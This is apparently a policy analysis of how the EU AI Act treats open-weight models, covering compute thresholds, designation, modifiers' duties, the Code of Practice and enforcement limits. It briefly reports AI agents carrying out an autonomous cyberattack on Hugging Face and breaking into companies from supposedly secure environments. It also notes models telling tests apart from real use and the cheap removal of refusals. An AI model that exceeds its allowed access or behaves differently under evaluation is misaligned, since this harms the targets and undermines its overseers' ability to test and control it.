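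A model can be slightly behind in general ability but far behind in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability when its weights were released. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a study of hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. A regulator who judged K3 by its general score would have overestimated the danger from its hacking ability.

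The gap also gives defenders time, which AISI recommends they use to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In AISI's main simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as the best closed model from about seven months earlier. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so real targets would be harder to attack. AISI also warned that two closed models released in April 2026 had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, and that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

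A rule that stops one developer from publishing weights reduces the danger only if other developers do not soon publish something as good, which is a difficulty for the advocates. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for nearly a month and had a higher general score. If Amazon had withheld them, a capable attacker would probably have used K3.1 Pro instead.

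### The security case for openness

Publishing weights also lets more people look for flaws, and AISI itself does some safety research that requires access to weights. In the hospital example, publication might be why someone found the flaw after a month rather than a year. Bengio and colleagues agree that openness makes such discoveries more likely, though not certain. They add that attackers can also study open models and use what they learn against similar closed ones.

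Open models also help defenders in other ways. A hospital can run one on its own machines to search its software for weaknesses without sending details of its network to an AI company. It may also save money. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models that performed similarly. Attackers benefit from the lower price too. Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may depend on how quickly organisations repair the flaws they find.

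The argument for independence from foreign suppliers is harder for the advocates to answer. The power to withdraw a hosted model is useful in an emergency, but it also lets a company or its government cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. RTHK described the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 as abrupt. The US government later lifted the restrictions, but a European hospital that depended on either model would have had no say. With an open model, the hospital could have kept using it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar case for owning AI instead of renting it, citing a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

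Closed models can also do damage without any help from a malicious user. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least shut the model down when this happens, unless someone has stolen a copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Thieves could strip out the safeguards, just as they could with a published model.

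These benefits are good reasons to publish models that are not very dangerous, but weaker reasons to publish a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because outside scrutiny might reveal the danger only after people had copied the weights.

### Can a test before release be relied on?

Testing before release is the last chance to keep an open-weight model from becoming available to everyone. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so these tests could miss a dangerous ability.

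A model's abilities can also grow after its weights are published. The Kimi announcement explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. That training helped raise the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 33.3% to 81%, and testing K3 as released would have given little warning of this. Few outsiders could do the same, because Moonshot knows its own model well and has a great deal of computing power, but some governments and large companies probably could.

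Developers can reduce this problem by testing the strongest version of the model that an attacker could plausibly make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Before publishing the weights, they can also give outside auditors full access, or release the model to progressively larger groups and watch for trouble. None of these checks would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI was still using internally. A check just before release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

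## How far did the final law meet the advocates' concerns?

The advocates got much of what they wanted for the most capable open models, and very little for the others. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must test it and reduce the risks even if the weights are public. Providers of other open-source models must provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. This is less than EleutherAI and its partners had offered during the negotiations, when they accepted risk assessment and documentation for every foundation model on the market.

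| What advocates asked for | What the law provides | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties for open and closed models | Equal duties for models with systemic risk, lighter ones for other open-source models | For the most capable models |
| Risk assessment before release | Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks | For the most capable models |
| Assessment by an outside body | Nothing in the Act, but a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Partly |
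| Know-your-customer checks | No such duty | No |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but developers need no permission to publish one | Partly |

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and suggests in its guidelines that providers assess risks thoroughly before key decisions, which surely include publishing the weights. But the provider decides whether to publish and does not need prior approval.

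The Commission's powers before a model's release are less clear. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, which FLI publishes, the New York Times found that the Act generally exempts testing done before release, which left the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in a legal grey area.

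Defenders of open release gained most from the absence of know-your-customer checks. Read literally, FLI's version would have ruled out unrestricted open weights altogether.

### Why early readers disagreed

In the days after the December 2023 deal, close observers of the negotiations disagreed about whether it exempted open source. The Washington Post reported "broad exemptions", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, celebrated. Sabrina Küspert, an EU AI policy specialist, said there were "no exemptions". Each description fits one tier of the law, because ordinary open models got relief and models with systemic risk did not.

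The negotiators announced the deal before publishing a final text, so even specialists had to guess at its details. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, described the two tiers accurately but hedged with "if I interpret" the articles correctly. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, another early analysis, said that the agreement "excludes" open-source models and then listed the duties that still applied to them.

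Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought the exemption went too far. He wanted minimum standards for open models trained with 10^24 FLOP (a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold) and adversarial testing for all foundation models. He cited an estimate by The Future Society that compliance would add only about 1% to the development costs of models of that size. He also recommended banning the open release of "quite highly-performing" models, and gave 10^23 FLOP as an example. The Commission now uses that figure to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so a ban at that level would have applied to nearly every open model the GPAI chapter covers.

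The exemption also reduces transparency, because published weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what they found. The legislators reasoned that a provider who publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is already open enough. A permissive licence does not guarantee openness about data either. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models had permissive licences but only 12% disclosed basic information about their training data. The exemption did not cause that gap, since the Act still requires a training summary from these providers.

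On the other hand, regulators can download an open model and test it without asking the developer. They would learn less about how the developer made it, but perhaps more about what it can do.

### Which open models cross the line?

A common formula gives a rough estimate of the computing used in a model's main training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

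Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The carve-back makes no difference to this model, because its licence already disqualifies it from the exemption. Meta published the model in 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to comply.

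DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25. Fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data also count, but they would have to use twice as much computing as the main run for V3 to reach the threshold.

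Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it could plausibly be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the main run would exceed the threshold only if the model used more than about 111 billion parameters at a time, or 4% of the total. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters. Moonshot's further training of K3 to make K3.1 Pro would count towards the same compute total, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

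The threshold was a compromise. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. It also predicted that any such threshold would become less useful as developers learned to train capable models with less computing. DeepSeek soon provided an example with R1, which it built on V3. By Raschka's measure, R1 was only about four months behind the best public closed models when it came out.

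Regulators also depend heavily on what providers tell them. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but the files don't record how many tokens the developer trained the model on. In November 2026, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing and test results, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

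### Can designation catch the rest?

The Commission can designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 as having systemic risk despite its modest training compute. It has had this power since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced that it has designated any open-weight model.

One obstacle is that the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models of the time, not with a fixed level of capability. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so on a strict reading most of them would never qualify as a systemic risk. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might not qualify simply because a closed model could do it better. The word "equivalent" leaves the Commission some room, and it can also consider a model's impact instead of its capabilities. But one measure of impact is the number of registered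 users, and people who download weights often don't register with anyone.

Designation may also come too late. Providers can know before training finishes that a model will cross the compute threshold, but a designated provider takes on the systemic-risk duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the weights are already online by then, the provider can still evaluate the model, report incidents and warn users, but it can no longer find problems before anyone downloads the model. For open models, a crude test that applies early, such as the compute threshold, may therefore be more useful than an accurate one that applies after release.

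The Commission could improve on both by lowering the threshold or adding benchmarks, which the Act lets it do without a new law. Hacker asked for a lower threshold in 2023, proposing 10^24 FLOP. That would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also many models that pose no unusual danger.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Under the Commission's one-third rule, someone who modifies Llama 3.1 405B would normally become the provider of the new version only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is almost four times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the threshold, so someone who does only this would not become a provider.

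If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computing went into the original model, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

Modifiers who exceed the limit have to document only their own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties. If the original was below the systemic-risk threshold, its training compute counts towards the new model's total. A company that started from DeepSeek-V3 would therefore reach the threshold after adding about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

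The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the cheap removal of safeguards. If so, a developer who publishes a model with systemic risk must assess it as though someone will remove its refusals, which is roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Nobody has that duty for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

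The rule makes sense for the hobbyists and small businesses who adapt open models, since few could afford to meet the safety duties. It also leaves the most worrying modifications to ordinary criminal law, though someone preparing an attack would be unlikely to comply with a duty to file documents with the AI Office.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns them into specific steps. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, as it did in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

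Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, evaluate the model, and release it only if the remaining risk is within that limit. Their safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. An open-weight developer would find it hard to meet this requirement with refusals alone. The developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data, or argue that the model is not dangerous even without safeguards. If neither works, the developer should keep the weights private.

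The Code therefore comes close to what Law and Krier wanted, which was to reconsider a release when tests reveal a danger. Its main weakness is that the developer sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, though in some cases they can send the full version up to 15 working days later. The AI Office can still demand changes to a hosted model after reading the report, but by then people may have been downloading an open model's weights for three weeks.

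Outside evaluators provide some check on the developer's judgement. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must use them unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To make that comparison, a developer needs detailed information about the other model, which it usually has only for its own models or for open ones. Publishing a well-tested model could therefore spare later developers an outside evaluation. This would be reasonable if the two models were alike, but benchmark scores can miss a dangerous skill.

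The Code also asks developers to protect their weights from theft, but this duty ends once they publish the weights. Developers of closed models are also exempt if anyone can download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little. Each strong open release may therefore lower the security the Code requires for weaker closed models.

The drafters changed the rules on acceptable-use policies, which tell users what they may do with a model. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed what a policy should contain, including how the provider would monitor use and when it would suspend users. An open-weight provider cannot do either for downloaded copies. In the final documentation form, a provider can link to its policy or state that it has none. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on FLI's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must keep this documentation for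 at least ten years, except for open-source models without systemic risk.

Meta, then one of the largest developers of open-weight models, refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It still has to comply with the Act. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they meet the duties by other means, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

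### What can enforcement do once the weights are out?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents such providers. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear how many publish their weights.

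The safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor their models after release. An open-weight developer can answer the question about evaluators as well as any other developer, but the other two make little sense once the weights are public.

On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering such measures (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

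A recall order would be much less effective against an open model than a hosted one, since nobody can retrieve downloaded weights. It would still have some value, because businesses would probably stop using a recalled model and its developer would have a strong reason to test the next one properly.

That reason is weaker if the provider has no business in Europe. Such a provider must still appoint an EU representative if its model has systemic risk, but *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that this may achieve little. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, yet people could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

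Cerqueira Da Costa makes a similar argument from data protection law. Five European regulators fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI about €100 million in total, and it refused to pay. He concludes that the EU has no leverage over developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because they give their models away and have no European assets to seize. This conclusion does not apply to all open-weight developers. Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all publish weights and earn a lot of money in Europe, so a fine would matter to them. A Chinese company that wants to sell hosted access to European businesses also has something to lose. The argument is strongest for developers that only want to publish their models, and they may also be the least likely to heed the AI Office.

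The AI Office also has few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit in July, and the New York Times put its AI safety unit at about 40 in September. These staff must also supervise closed models, and in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents. There seems to have been no public enforcement action against an open-weight model by early December.

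CEPS proposes giving duties to the sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, but does not specify what those duties would be. Harris made a similar suggestion in 2023. Before listing a very large model, a site might have to check that its developer had notified the Commission. It might also have to remove a model quickly after a recall. Hugging Face would probably comply, because it is easier to find than an anonymous uploader and could lose European users if it refused.

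Duties on hosting sites would make a recalled model harder for casual users and most companies to find. They would do less to stop determined attackers because, as CEPS acknowledges, copies also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks. The duties would also need a high threshold, or hosting sites might protect themselves by rejecting small research projects that pose no serious risk. A check before the first upload would be more useful than a takedown afterwards, but it would work only if the site could tell which models to check.
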